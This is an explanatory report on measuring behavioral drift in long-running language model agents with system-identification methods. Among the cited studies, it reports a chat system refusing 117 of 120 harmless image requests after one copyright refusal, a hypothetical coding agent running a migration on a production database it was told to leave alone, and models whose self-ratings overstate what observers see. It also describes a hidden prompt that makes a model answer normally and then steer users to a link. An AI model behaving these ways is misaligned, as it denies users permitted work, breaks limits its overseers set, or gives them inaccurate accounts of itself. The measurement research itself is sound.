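# Measuring behavioral drift in long-running language model agents with system identification

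## What is behavioral drift, and what is system identification?

Behavioral drift is a change in how a language model agent behaves during an interaction, while the underlying model stays the same. An agent that starts a session as a patient tutor may be curt by the fiftieth message, or may have stopped following a rule the user set at the start. System identification is a method from control engineering. To learn how a furnace responds to its burner, engineers feed it chosen inputs, record the temperature, and fit a mathematical model to the data. Applying this method to drift would mean sending the agent a message, scoring the replies that follow, and working out how far its behavior moved and how fast it came back.

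### Agents, context and turns

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that takes in text and generates more text. It processes text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. The weights don't change in ordinary use.

The context does change. It is all the text that goes into the model when it produces its next output. The glossary in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) includes in the context the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which users typically don't see), the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool output.

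An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers give models access to web search, databases and other software, so that a model can take an action, receive the result and decide what to do next. A turn is one message and the reply to it. The message may come from a person or from software, such as the error log a coding agent receives from its last test run.

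Each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes this as a loop in which every action changes the context the model receives next. An early message can therefore affect a late reply even though the model's weights don't change, either because the message is still in the context or because it shaped replies that are. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, explains that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning accumulate over a long session. Eventually they reach the limit of what the model accepts. One remedy is compaction, which replaces old context with a summary so that the session can continue.

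### Drift in persona, goal adherence and refusal

Persona is the character an agent keeps up: its tone, its apparent expertise, and the role a developer assigned to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives the example of a model playing a novice student in a usability test. If the model starts answering like an expert partway through, the results are meaningless. Drift can be sudden. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, compared models' answers after a real session history with their answers after filler text of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was past the benchmark's drift threshold at the first step, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed below it at every point measured over 1,500 steps.

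Goal adherence is the extent to which an agent keeps to its task and to the limits on that task. Suppose a user starts by telling a coding agent to leave the production database alone, and two hundred turns later the agent runs a migration on it. The instruction is still in the context, but it influences the output far less than it did at first. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, describes constraints given once at the start of a long task as eroding in this way, though the paper measures the trace that a prompt leaves in a model's internal activations, not whether agents break rules.

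An agent's refusal behavior can drift toward complying with requests it turned down earlier or toward declining harmless ones. *The Violation State* (2026) documents the latter in a commercial-style chat interface that generates images. After one request triggered a copyright refusal, the system refused 117 of the next 120 image requests in the affected sessions. Only starting a new conversation stopped the refusals.

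From here on, "behavioral drift" means a change in one model's behavior within a single interaction, which a fresh session undoes. The model's weights stay the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead uses "drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies when its developer retrains it, which alters the weights and produces a different model. One of its test cases is a model fine-tuned on harmful advice.

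### How system identification works

A dynamic system is one whose output depends on its past as well as on its present input. MathWorks' *System Identification Overview* gives the example of a car seat, whose shape depends on the passenger's weight and on how long the passenger has been sitting. An agent's reply likewise depends on the latest message and on everything before it.

MathWorks describes a four-step procedure for system identification. The first step is to measure the system's input and output. The second is to choose a model structure, which is an equation with some unknown numbers. The third is to estimate those numbers from the data, usually by minimizing the gap between the model's output and the measured output. The fourth is to evaluate the result and, if it isn't good enough, go back and change the structure or the experiment.

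For an agent, the input u[t] might be how hostile the user's message is at turn t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The output y[t] might be how far the reply departs from the agent's assigned tone, minus how far it would have departed without any hostility. Turning text into such numbers is hard, but the logic of the method is the same whichever measures are chosen.

It matters that the experimenter picks the input. In an ordinary chat log, users may turn hostile because the agent has already become curt, and the log alone is not enough to determine how much of the curtness the hostility caused. If the experimenter decides in advance, ideally at random, which turns get a hostile message, the agent's behavior can't have caused the input.

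A model with enough adjustable parameters will fit the noise in its data, so a fair evaluation tests it on a session that was not used for fitting. MathWorks distinguishes prediction, which uses the measured past outputs, from simulation, which runs the model forward from a starting point using only the inputs. Simulation is the harder test when the output changes slowly. If an agent's tone barely changes from turn to turn, repeating the last score predicts the next one fairly well, so a model can look accurate without having captured any effect of the input.

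### Linearity and time invariance

The simplest useful models are linear and time-invariant (LTI). Linearity means that doubling the input doubles the response, and that two inputs together produce the sum of the responses each would have produced alone. Time invariance means that the response doesn't depend on when the input arrives, so delaying the input by ten turns produces the same response ten turns later.

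Linearity and time invariance are strong assumptions to make about an agent. Linearity would mean that a message twice as hostile shifts the agent's tone twice as far, and time invariance would mean that an insult has exactly the same effect at turn 80 as at turn 3. There are good reasons to doubt both, but engineers tend to start with these assumptions because a linear model is often good enough and its predictions are specific enough that errors are easy to see.

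What makes LTI systems so convenient is that one experiment characterizes them completely. Give the system a single brief input of size 1 and record the output over the following turns. This record is the impulse response, h[k], where k counts turns since the input. Any other input is just a series of such impulses of various sizes at various times, so the output is the sum of the responses to each:

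y[t] = Σ h[k] · u[t − k], summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the convolution sum. In words, the score at turn t is a weighted total of past inputs, and the impulse response supplies the weights. (The sum starts at k = 1 because in the example below an input first shows up in the output one turn later. It also assumes that the system started at rest; any initial deviation adds a term of its own, which dies away if the system is stable.)

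### One equation, worked through

Consider an agent whose tone obeys

y[t+1] = 0.8 y[t] + 0.5 u[t]

This is a first-order difference equation. *Linearity, Time Invariance, Parameter Identification* (2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, uses the same type of equation to model the temperature of a heated nozzle. The numbers here are invented. Each turn, 80% of the existing deviation remains, and each unit of hostility in the latest message adds half a unit.

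**Impulse response.** Suppose an agent receives one hostile message of size 1 and every other message is neutral. The deviation is 0.5 on the next turn, then 0.4, then 0.32, following h[k] = 0.5 × 0.8^(k−1). The 0.8 is the carry-over coefficient, the fraction of a deviation that survives to the next turn, which engineers call the pole. It determines the half-life, the number of turns in which a deviation falls by half, which here is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 turns. The impulse response therefore shows how long one hostile message affects later replies. In this example, half the effect is gone in about three turns and roughly nine tenths in ten.

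The convolution sum also handles more complicated histories. Suppose a second message, twice as hostile, arrives three turns after the first. One turn later, the first message still contributes 0.256 and the second contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 1.256. Stepping the original equation forward turn by turn gives the same number.

Hostility and tone have no natural units, and rescaling either score changes the 0.5 but not the carry-over coefficient (0.8) or the half-life. Two laboratories whose rating scales are straight-line conversions of each other could therefore compare half-lives, even if they couldn't compare the size of the initial effect.

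If the coefficient is 0, the agent has no memory and the deviation vanishes after one turn, while at 1 the deviation never fades. A negative coefficient makes the deviation change sign every turn, as if the agent overcorrected each time. With −0.8, for example, the sequence is 0.5, −0.4, 0.32. A first-order equation can't produce a slower oscillation, such as a ten-turn cycle. That requires a model in which the output depends on at least two previous outputs, like MathWorks's model of a weight bouncing on a spring.

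The **step response** is how the deviation changes when the input switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, as when a user turns hostile and remains so. The deviation rises through 0.5, 0.9, 1.22 and 1.476 and levels off at 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5, taking eleven turns to pass 90% of that level. The final level is five times the effect of a single message one turn later, because each new message adds to what remains of the earlier messages' effects. This is the quantity to know for a lasting change in an agent's circumstances, such as a rewritten system prompt or a persistently rude customer. A researcher who tests only isolated messages could badly underestimate the effect of such a change.

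The step gives a quick way to estimate both numbers from data. The method in MIT's slides is to note the level at which the output settles, then switch the input off and count the turns, M, until the output has fallen by half. The carry-over coefficient is 0.5^(1/M), and the input's coefficient is the settled level times one minus the carry-over. In the example, the output falls from 2.5 through 2.0 and 1.6 to 1.28, so M is about 3. The estimates are 0.79 and 0.52, close to the true values of 0.8 and 0.5. Real scores are noisy, so a serious fit would use the whole record. MathWorks also warns that a single step seldom excites a system enough to reveal its dynamics.

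**Frequency response.** If the input is a sine wave, the output of a stable LTI system settles into a sine wave of the same period, with a different height and a delay. The gain is the output's height divided by the input's, and the phase is the delay as a fraction of the cycle. In the example, the gain is 0.5 / √(1.64 − 1.6 cos ω), where ω is 2π divided by the period in turns.

| Input completes a cycle every | Gain | Output lags by |
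|---|---|---|
| never (constant input) | 2.5 | – |
| 20 turns | 1.45 | 3.6 turns |
| 8 turns | 0.70 | 2.2 turns |
| 4 turns | 0.39 | 1.4 turns |
| 2 turns (alternates every turn) | 0.28 | 1 turn |

An agent like this responds more to slow changes in its input than to fast ones, which mostly cancel out. Its behavior would follow a user whose mood changed over twenty turns, but if the user were hostile and neutral on alternate turns, it would settle near a middling level and vary only slightly. With inputs alternating between 1 and 0, the deviation eventually switches between about 1.39 and 1.11. The lag between input and behavior matters to anyone who wants to correct drift with reminders. If reminders act on the agent through the same equation, a single reminder has its largest effect on the very next turn, but the effects of successive reminders accumulate. If a developer strengthened and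 relaxed the reminders over a twenty-turn cycle, their combined effect would peak between three and four turns after the reminders were strongest.

If an agent were exactly an LTI system, measuring its step and frequency responses would be redundant, since both follow from the impulse response. In practice, measuring them helps with noise. A single message may shift the score by less than the ordinary variation between replies, whereas a sustained input builds up a larger effect and a periodic input allows averaging over many cycles. Using several kinds of input also tests the LTI model. If the half-life estimated from single messages fails to predict the response to a sustained change, that is evidence against the LTI model that a researcher using only one kind of input would miss.

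### What real data do to a half-life

Some published measurements allow a rough comparison with the example. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) studied conversations that reached a high level of disclosure (D4) at turn 7 and then dropped back to D1 for four turns. It compared a model's behavior in these conversations with its behavior on another trajectory. Of 38 differences detectable at turn 7, 30 were still distinguishable from zero at turn 11. The fitted share of the difference that remained at turn 11 ranged across models from 38% for Phi-4 to 78% for Qwen3-32B.

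If the fading was exponential, as in the 0.8 equation, those shares correspond to carry-over coefficients of about 0.79 and 0.94, or half-lives of about 3 and 11 turns. The conversion depends on that assumption, which four turns are too few to check. The second half-life is also nearly three times as long as the four turns used to estimate it. The study does not establish whether the disclosure itself caused the difference or whether any recent conversation history would have.

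In *The Violation State*, the refusal rate stayed nearly constant after the trigger. It was 97.5% in the first two minutes, 98.1% between two and five minutes, and 96.4% after that, with no attempt later than about nine minutes. Taken at face value, these rates imply a carry-over coefficient of 1. *The Violation State* interprets this as the system setting a flag for the whole session, and such a flag could well be in the software around the model. But a refusal rate so close to 100% also makes decay hard to detect, because the underlying tendency to refuse could weaken a good deal before the rate fell noticeably.

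A prompt's influence may also have no single half-life. Xiang gave models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text and tracked how the difference in their internal activations shrank. The difference fell roughly as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. Under a power law, each halving takes longer than the one before. With an exponent of 0.6, a difference that halves between token 100 and about token 320 doesn't halve again until about token 1,000. A researcher who fitted the 0.8 equation to the early part of such a record would predict that the prompt's influence became negligible much earlier than it did. Internal activations aren't behavior, so this doesn't settle how an agent's tone or goals would fade, but it gives researchers a reason to report the range of turns over which they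 measured a half-life.

### The existing pieces

Researchers have worked on most parts of this programme separately, but as of December 2026, no published study appears to combine them. Such a study would apply impulses, sustained changes and periodic inputs to the same agents, fit a dynamic model to persona, goal adherence and refusal, and test the model on new sessions.

Research on single disturbances is the most advanced. Besides the disclosure and refusal studies, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* varies the amount of text injected into a model's loop, as a test of linearity requires. Other experiments test reminders. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a second model monitors the conversation and writes a correction of two to four sentences. The correction applies only to the next reply, so it is in effect an impulse against the drift.

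Periodic inputs and linear models have so far been used on language models for purposes other than measuring drift. Wang's *MathBode* varies one number in a mathematics problem along a sine wave and computes the gain and phase of the model's answers relative to the exact solutions. This is the technique in the table above, but the wave runs across versions of a problem rather than turns of a conversation, so the lag doesn't measure how long an agent takes to respond to a message. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) cites work by Wilson and Akrout that fitted linear models to the sequence of tokens within a single response to distinguish factual answers from hallucinated ones.

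*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) adds an external emotional state with adjustable inertia to an agent, which then recovers from disturbances gradually, over several turns. This shows that simple dynamics can govern an agent's tone when a designer adds them. System identification would have to determine whether similar dynamics exist in an agent without the addition. The closest work to the full method, *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026), is a proposal about people. It presents a framework for identifying behavioral systems from their responses to deliberate disturbances. It also warns that the true system may lie outside every model the researcher considers, in which case more data will not correct the mismatch.

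Nosrati and colleagues call research combining language models and control "fragmented, with no unified framework". Amo Alonso and Pavone have since proposed a framework. They argue that the interaction between a model and the world requires fully data-driven methods, because nobody can write down equations for it. They do not apply system identification to drift over turns.

The published results are hard to combine, partly because they measure time in different units. *Beyond Small Talk* uses turns, *ContextEcho* uses agent steps, Xiang uses tokens and *The Violation State* mostly uses minutes. A half-life in one of these units can be converted to another only if someone recorded both.

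## What are the input, the output and the state when the system is a conversation?

The equations in the previous section take one number per turn as input and give one number per turn as output. A conversation is text, so fitting such a model requires first deciding how to score the messages, how to score the replies and what counts as one unit of time. These choices can change the half-life measured on the same session, and even whether the agent appears to drift at all.

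### The conversation as a control system

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, defined a language model as a system with a control input. The definition has five parts:

- Time counts tokens.
- The state is the whole sequence of tokens so far.
- The input at each moment is either one token or nothing.
- The transition rule adds one token to the sequence. If there is an input token, it goes on the end. If there is none, the model samples a token from its own next-token probabilities.
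- The readout, which is what an observer gets, is the most recent r tokens.

The state is therefore just text, and it grows at every step, unlike the temperature of a furnace. The user and the model also take turns writing, whereas a furnace gains heat from its burner and loses heat through its walls at the same time.

Bhargava and colleagues used this definition to test how far a short input can push the output, a property engineers call controllability. For at least 97% of the Wikipedia passages they tried, they found a string of up to ten tokens that made the model produce the correct next token when placed in front of the passage. Some of the least likely next tokens became the most likely after adding four tokens or fewer. The models were small by today's standards (7 to 40 billion parameters), and the strings don't resemble anything a user would type because an optimizer found them.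 Still, the result suggests that the length of an input can be a poor guide to its effect.

Tokens are an awkward clock for persona, because nobody can judge an agent's tone from one token. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, define a dialogue in turns instead:

x[t] = φ(x[t−1], …, x[0]; u[t−1], …, u[0]) and y[t] = h(x[t])

Here x[t] is the model's reply at turn t (x[0] is the opening prompt), u is the user's input, φ is the language model, and h is a readout map that turns a reply into a number, such as a classifier's formality score. The first-order equation in the previous section replaces the whole conversation history with one number, the latest score. Whether such a drastic simplification works has to be tested against data.

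Cheng and colleagues also note that their guarantees hold only for the inputs, starting prompts and readout map that the researcher chose. A half-life likewise describes an agent together with a scoring scheme, and a different scheme may give a different half-life for the same agent.

### Turning messages into numbers

The simplest way to code an input is by presence, for example 1 if the message contains an insult and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher can then test whether the effects of two insults add up, but not whether an insult twice as strong has twice the effect, because this coding doesn't record strength.

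Counting tokens gives a graded input, and *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* varied the dose this way. But a token count doesn't fully describe the input, because equal doses of different kinds of text had different effects. At high doses, with the full history in the context, passages stitched together from different texts pushed 74–79% of runs out of their original pattern through to the end of the run, while repeated copies of the same text did so in 54–58%. The paper suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal from which to recover.

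Another option is to rate the input's intensity. Cheng and colleagues asked models for a story with a formality between 0 and 1, scored the result, told the model how far off it was, and repeated this for five turns. With five worked examples in the first request, two of the three models could reach the whole range, but the formality they produced often differed from the formality requested. Without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random. The replies also overshot the target, although the feedback stated both the requested and produced values.

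Inputs labeled "low", "moderate" and "high" are ordered, but they may not be equally spaced. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Observers' ratings averaged 0.35, 15.6 and 20.0 on a 36-point scale. If a researcher codes the labels as 1, 2 and 3, the response seems to flatten sharply, since the first step adds about 15 points and the second about 4. But unequal spacing between the three descriptions could produce the same pattern. Before testing linearity, the researcher needs to scale the inputs independently of the agent's replies, for example by asking separate raters how intense each description or message is.

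### Turning replies into numbers

When researchers measure persona, the output is usually a score from a judge, a second language model that rates the reply against a rubric. When they measure refusal, each reply gives only a yes or a no. To estimate a refusal rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points, they need roughly 100 replies at the same turn, which means running 100 copies of the session.

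A researcher with access to next-token probabilities can also measure how far they diverge from those of a reference model, such as a copy that has just received its instructions. The standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, so it can't distinguish an agent that has become too formal from one that has become too casual, and it would hide the sign changes of an oscillation. For small deviations, it is roughly proportional to the square of the deviation, so if an agent's tone recovers with a half-life of three turns, the divergence will have a half-life of about one and a half turns.

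An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* computed embeddings over three windows: the latest reply, the last three replies, and the last 4,000 characters of the conversation. A longer window gives the measure memory that doesn't come from the agent. For example, an agent that recovered completely after one bad reply would still look disturbed for three steps on the three-reply measure. The 4,000-character window can also include the injected text, so that measure jumps as soon as the text goes in, even if the model ignores it.

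With access to a model's weights, researchers can measure its internal activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) follows activations through a "persona space" over conversations of many turns, and treats movement away from the region of the default assistant as drift. This gives a measurement at every turn without putting test questions to the model, but the measurement may not match behavior. *ContextEcho*, the benchmark of long coding sessions, pushed the activations of the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant region. As the push grew stronger, the internal measure recovered steadily but the judge's score of the replies didn't, and the correlation between the two was −0.80. This was one intervention on one layer of one model, so it doesn't rule out a link, but researchers shouldn't assume that a half-life measured in activations is the half-life of the behavior.

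Some outputs can be measured without a judge. *ContextEcho* asked models for a single command with no introduction and used a program to check the format and length. At one late point in a real coding session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers 13.8 times as long as it did after filler text. When the request specified the exact output, such as one word or a fixed piece of JSON, the length didn't change. A researcher who used only these strict requests would have missed the change in the agent's behavior.

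### Turns, steps or tokens

A coding agent may call a dozen tools before it answers the user, so one turn can contain many agent steps. *ContextEcho* reports the number of turns and agent steps for three sessions. The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

| Session | Turns | Agent steps | Steps per turn | A 10-turn half-life, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,242 | 9,643 | 7.8 | 78 |
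| Manuscript writing | 445 | 3,746 | 8.4 | 84 |
| Document work | 458 | 4,918 | 10.7 | 107 |

The carry-over coefficient changes too. At 7.8 steps per turn, a coefficient of 0.8 per turn is the same as 0.97 per step.

These conversions use averages, but within a session one turn may take two steps and the next may take forty. If drift depends on steps, its half-life in turns will vary across the session, and the agent will seem to violate time invariance only because time was measured in turns. Measuring time in tokens adds another problem, because drift can make replies longer and so increase the number of tokens that pass in each turn.

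Turns are the natural default unit of time when the experimenter controls one message per turn. Logging steps and tokens as well takes little extra work, and a researcher can then fit the same model using each unit and see which gives the most consistent half-life across sessions.

### Can replies reveal a hidden persona state?

One could describe an agent as having a persona state, a hidden variable that drifts and shows in the replies. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to determine its state. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models are observable.

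They treat the state as a window holding the last c tokens, and every token the model writes enters the window. Their first result is that once the model has written c tokens, anyone who has read them knows the entire state. An observer who also knows the opening prompt knows the state from the start.

This changes when there is a system prompt that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B one of 100 different one-token system prompts and had them continue ordinary sentences, always choosing the most likely token. After as many as 100 tokens of output, the largest group of system prompts that produced identical text made up 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. User prompts optimized to expose the differences shrank the largest group to 1% in a test on GPT-2, but didn't eliminate it. The models with hidden prompts were therefore not observable.

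Two conversations can differ in a way that doesn't show in the current replies but changes later ones. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B answer a question exactly as it would have without the prompt, up to a certain point, and then direct the user to a link. Before that point, a reader could not have told from the replies whether the prompt was present.

These were small models with artificial prompts, and a page of instructions about an agent's character would presumably leave more trace in its replies than a single token does. Observability also depends on what the observer can see. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) recovered hidden prompts from next-token probabilities, in one case raising the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. In *Language Models are Injective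 and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal activations, and gave an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those activations. Both results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, whose observer sees only the words.

A researcher who runs the agent's software therefore has a copy of the state, which is the context. The hard part is working out which features of 100,000 tokens of text affect the agent's tone. In this setting, a "persona state" is a summary of the context that helps predict replies.

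Someone testing a commercial agent from outside may not see everything the agent receives, because the provider may add hidden instructions, stored memories or summaries of earlier text. They can still fit a model with a state variable and check its predictions. But different hidden states can produce the same replies, so a good fit doesn't show that the variable corresponds to anything inside the agent. *ContextEcho* avoids this problem by defining persona drift as a change in the observable style of responses, with no claim about a latent state.

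Hidden instructions are less of a problem if they stay constant. The disturbed and undisturbed sessions then have the same instructions, so the difference between them still measures the effect of the disturbance under those instructions. Instructions that the provider changes partway through are worse, because they act as an unrecorded input.

### Why a test question disturbs the session

Asking an agent a question at turn 50 to measure its persona adds the question and the answer to the context, so they are an input like any other.

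Suppose each test question shifts the agent's tone by 0.1 in the 0.8 equation. A single question has little effect because the shift soon fades. If the researcher asks at every turn, the shift builds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. This shift is present at every measurement, so the record looks like drift that would have happened without the questions.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured the immediate effect of a question on a model's internal states. Martorell and Bianchi recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and used the models' activations to track wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At each turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then compared the activations at the start of its answer with those at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. The question shifted the internal measure by a median of 3.1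 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by just as much, so the effect isn't limited to questions about feelings. They removed each question before the conversation continued, so they didn't measure how long the shift would have lasted.

### Copy, ask, discard

*ContextEcho* avoids contaminating the session by putting its questions to copies, a procedure it calls snapshot-then-probe. It works as follows:

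1. Take a recorded session and copy its context up to agent step t.
2. Make a second context with the same number of characters and the same turn structure, but fill it with meaningless text in the style of lorem ipsum.
3. Add the same ending to both: a sentence that sets the coding task aside, then a test question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"
4. Let the model answer in each copy, then discard the copies. The original session never contains the question.
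5. Have a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which context it came from.
6. Subtract the score after the real session from the score after the filler, and average over the questions.

As a formula, the drift gap at step t is

Δ(t) = (1/|P|) Σ [J_filler(t, p) − J_real(t, p)], summed over the questions p in the set P

where J is the judge's score, averaged over different wordings if there are several. A positive gap means that the real session made the answers less assistant-like. In one pair of answers, the model disclaimed any preference after the filler and scored 3, then committed to Python after the real session and scored 0. Averaged over five questions about coding and 12 points in the main session, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real text, a gap of 0.83. As a check, *ContextEcho* also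 asked factual questions, such as the capital of France. The gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was 0.200 against a lorem ipsum reference and 0.684 against a fresh session with no history. Much of the difference from a fresh session seems to come with any long context, whatever it contains. The lorem ipsum reference is therefore the right one for measuring the effect of the content. The fresh session is more relevant to a user who wants to know how different the agent is from the one they started with.

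A small gap can also be misleading when both scores are near the bottom of the scale. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of only −0.05, but it scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session, so it had little room to drift further. Anyone reporting a gap should therefore report both scores.

Asking the question in a copy of the session keeps it from affecting the session itself, but its wording can still affect the answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 late in the session, including the sentence that sets the coding task aside lowered the score after the real text from 0.92 to 0.66. The gap between the two copies changed little, from 1.18 without the sentence to about 1.1 with it. Absolute scores are therefore more sensitive to the wording than differences are.

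*ContextEcho* replays finished sessions, and most of its 23 models read a history that a Claude model had written. System identification would instead require the agent to continue from its own replies, because that feedback is part of what the experiment measures. The researcher can still fork a live session at every turn. If the test involves actions, the fork must copy the agent's files and databases as well as its context, because a test of whether the agent will delete a table might otherwise delete the real one.

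### How large is the measurement error?

For the 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, *ContextEcho* found a mean gap of +0.165 on the 0–3 scale using its main judge. It then scored the answers with judges from five model families, and their mean gaps ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so even the direction of the drift depended on the judge. The consensus of all five was +0.037, about 1% of the scale. The consensus of the Claude Sonnet and GPT judges was +0.025 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.060), which is indistinguishable from zero.

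The judges did agree on comparisons between agents. All five found larger gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also agreed more closely on strong drift than on weak drift. With 25 wordings of each question, the Sonnet judge gave Haiku 4.5 a gap of 0.90 and the GPT-5 judge gave it 0.82, even though the two judges assigned the same score to only 55% of individual answers.

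Small samples produced errors as large as any disagreement between judges. In an earlier check with five answers per context, GPT-5 gave Haiku 4.5 a gap of −0.20. Both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00 with five answers, but +0.44 and +0.54 when *ContextEcho* repeated the test with 125. Technical problems, including empty replies from the company serving the model, caused part of the error. Agreement between two judges does not protect against a bad sample, because both score the same answers.

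A consistent bias in the judge does little harm to an estimate of dynamics. If a judge always scores half a point too low, the error cancels in the drift gap, and an evenly compressed scale does not change the half-life. Random error does more harm. If half of the variance in the scores is noise and a researcher estimates the carry-over coefficient by regressing each score on the previous one, a true coefficient of 0.8 will come out as about 0.4, and the estimated half-life will be 0.8 turns instead of 3.1. The simplest remedy is to average several forked probes at each turn.

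Sampling can also make two undisturbed runs of the same setup behave differently, and this variation is called the stochastic floor. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which studies the effects of a developer swapping the model behind an agent, counts a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. The same rule makes sense for drift within a session.

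Measurement error may also change as the session goes on. In the persona experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, agreement among three judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges had shown excellent agreement with five psychologists, but that check used single accounts of a workday, not long conversations. If the scores get noisier over time, the added noise may appear in a fitted model as a change in the agent.

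### What the agent reports and what observers see

An agent can also rate itself. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared self-ratings with observer ratings in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. The models playing people with ADHD filled in a symptom questionnaire at turns 6, 12 and 18, and the three judges completed the observer version from the conversation so far. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

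| High-intensity persona | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |

Self-reports rated the persona as strong at the end as at the beginning, but observers' ratings fell. The decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

One likely reason for the difference is that the persona description is still in the model's context, so the model can fill in the questionnaire from it whether or not the persona shows in its conversation. The observers see only the conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also offer explanations in which the persona does not fade. The topic may have moved away from situations where symptoms would show, the neutral conversation partner may have given the models little to react to, or the judges may rate longer texts differently.

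The judges rated all the turns so far, which could also hide some of the fading. If each rating was a simple average over those turns, the observer scores imply averages of 17.5 for turns 1–6, 13.1 for turns 7–12 and 11.4 for turns 13–18. The decline would then be 6.1 points instead of 3.5, and it would be faster. If the persona fades exponentially toward a fixed level, the published ratings give a half-life of about eight turns, and the reconstructed ones about four. Three data points are far too few to rely on either figure, but the comparison shows how much slower a cumulative score can make the fading look.

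Martorell and Bianchi found a similar mismatch in numeric ratings. Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the internal measures of the same states fell. Where a rating had a significant positive relationship with the internal measure taken before the question, that measure explained only 2.0% of the rating's variance. The measure taken after the question explained 13.6%. Ratings depend partly on the internal states, because artificially shifting a state changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But a rating was most closely related to the state it was supposed to describe in only 9 of 32 cases. Larger models did no better on this, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

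The same caution applies to goal adherence, because an agent that can still recite the rule about the production database may break it on the next step. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* asks agents about their commitment to a policy before giving them a task that tests it, and warns that checking verbal commitment alone may miss a change in behavior. A forked probe of goal adherence should therefore give the copy an opportunity to break the rule and record what it does.

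## How does behavior change when no test input is applied?

Suppose a researcher sends an agent a hostile message at turn 10, and the agent's tone score drops from 2.5 to 2.0 by turn 20. The message may have caused the drop, or the score may have been falling anyway. To find out, the researcher needs a second copy of the session with a neutral message at turn 10. The effect of the hostile message at each later turn is the difference between the two copies' scores. The neutral copy is the baseline for every test input. The shape of its curve is also an early clue to whether a first-order model could describe the agent.

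An agent still receives input when no test input is applied, because a user or a tool writes to it at every turn. In most studies, the content of that input affected the agent's behavior more than the amount did.

### Instructions that faded within eight turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight turns. Each copy had a short system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given turn, they replaced its partner's message with a test question, and a small program scored the answer from 0 to 1. The answer never entered the conversation, so this was a forked probe. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

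Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the explanation. When a language model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight. If every token had the same weight, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention at token 1,000 and 5% at token 2,000. They tracked the prompt's actual share in one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It held roughly steady while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns, so the prompt seemed to lose attention to the partner's text rather than to the chatbot's own.

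The researchers note that they observed the two declines together but did not show that one caused the other. They also built a method that boosts attention to the system prompt, which gave a better trade-off between following the prompt and general performance than two alternatives. This suggests that attention affects how well a model follows its prompt, but something else could have caused the original decline. Both chatbots date from 2023, so the eight-turn figure is weak evidence about current agents.

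### Personas that fade toward the model's default

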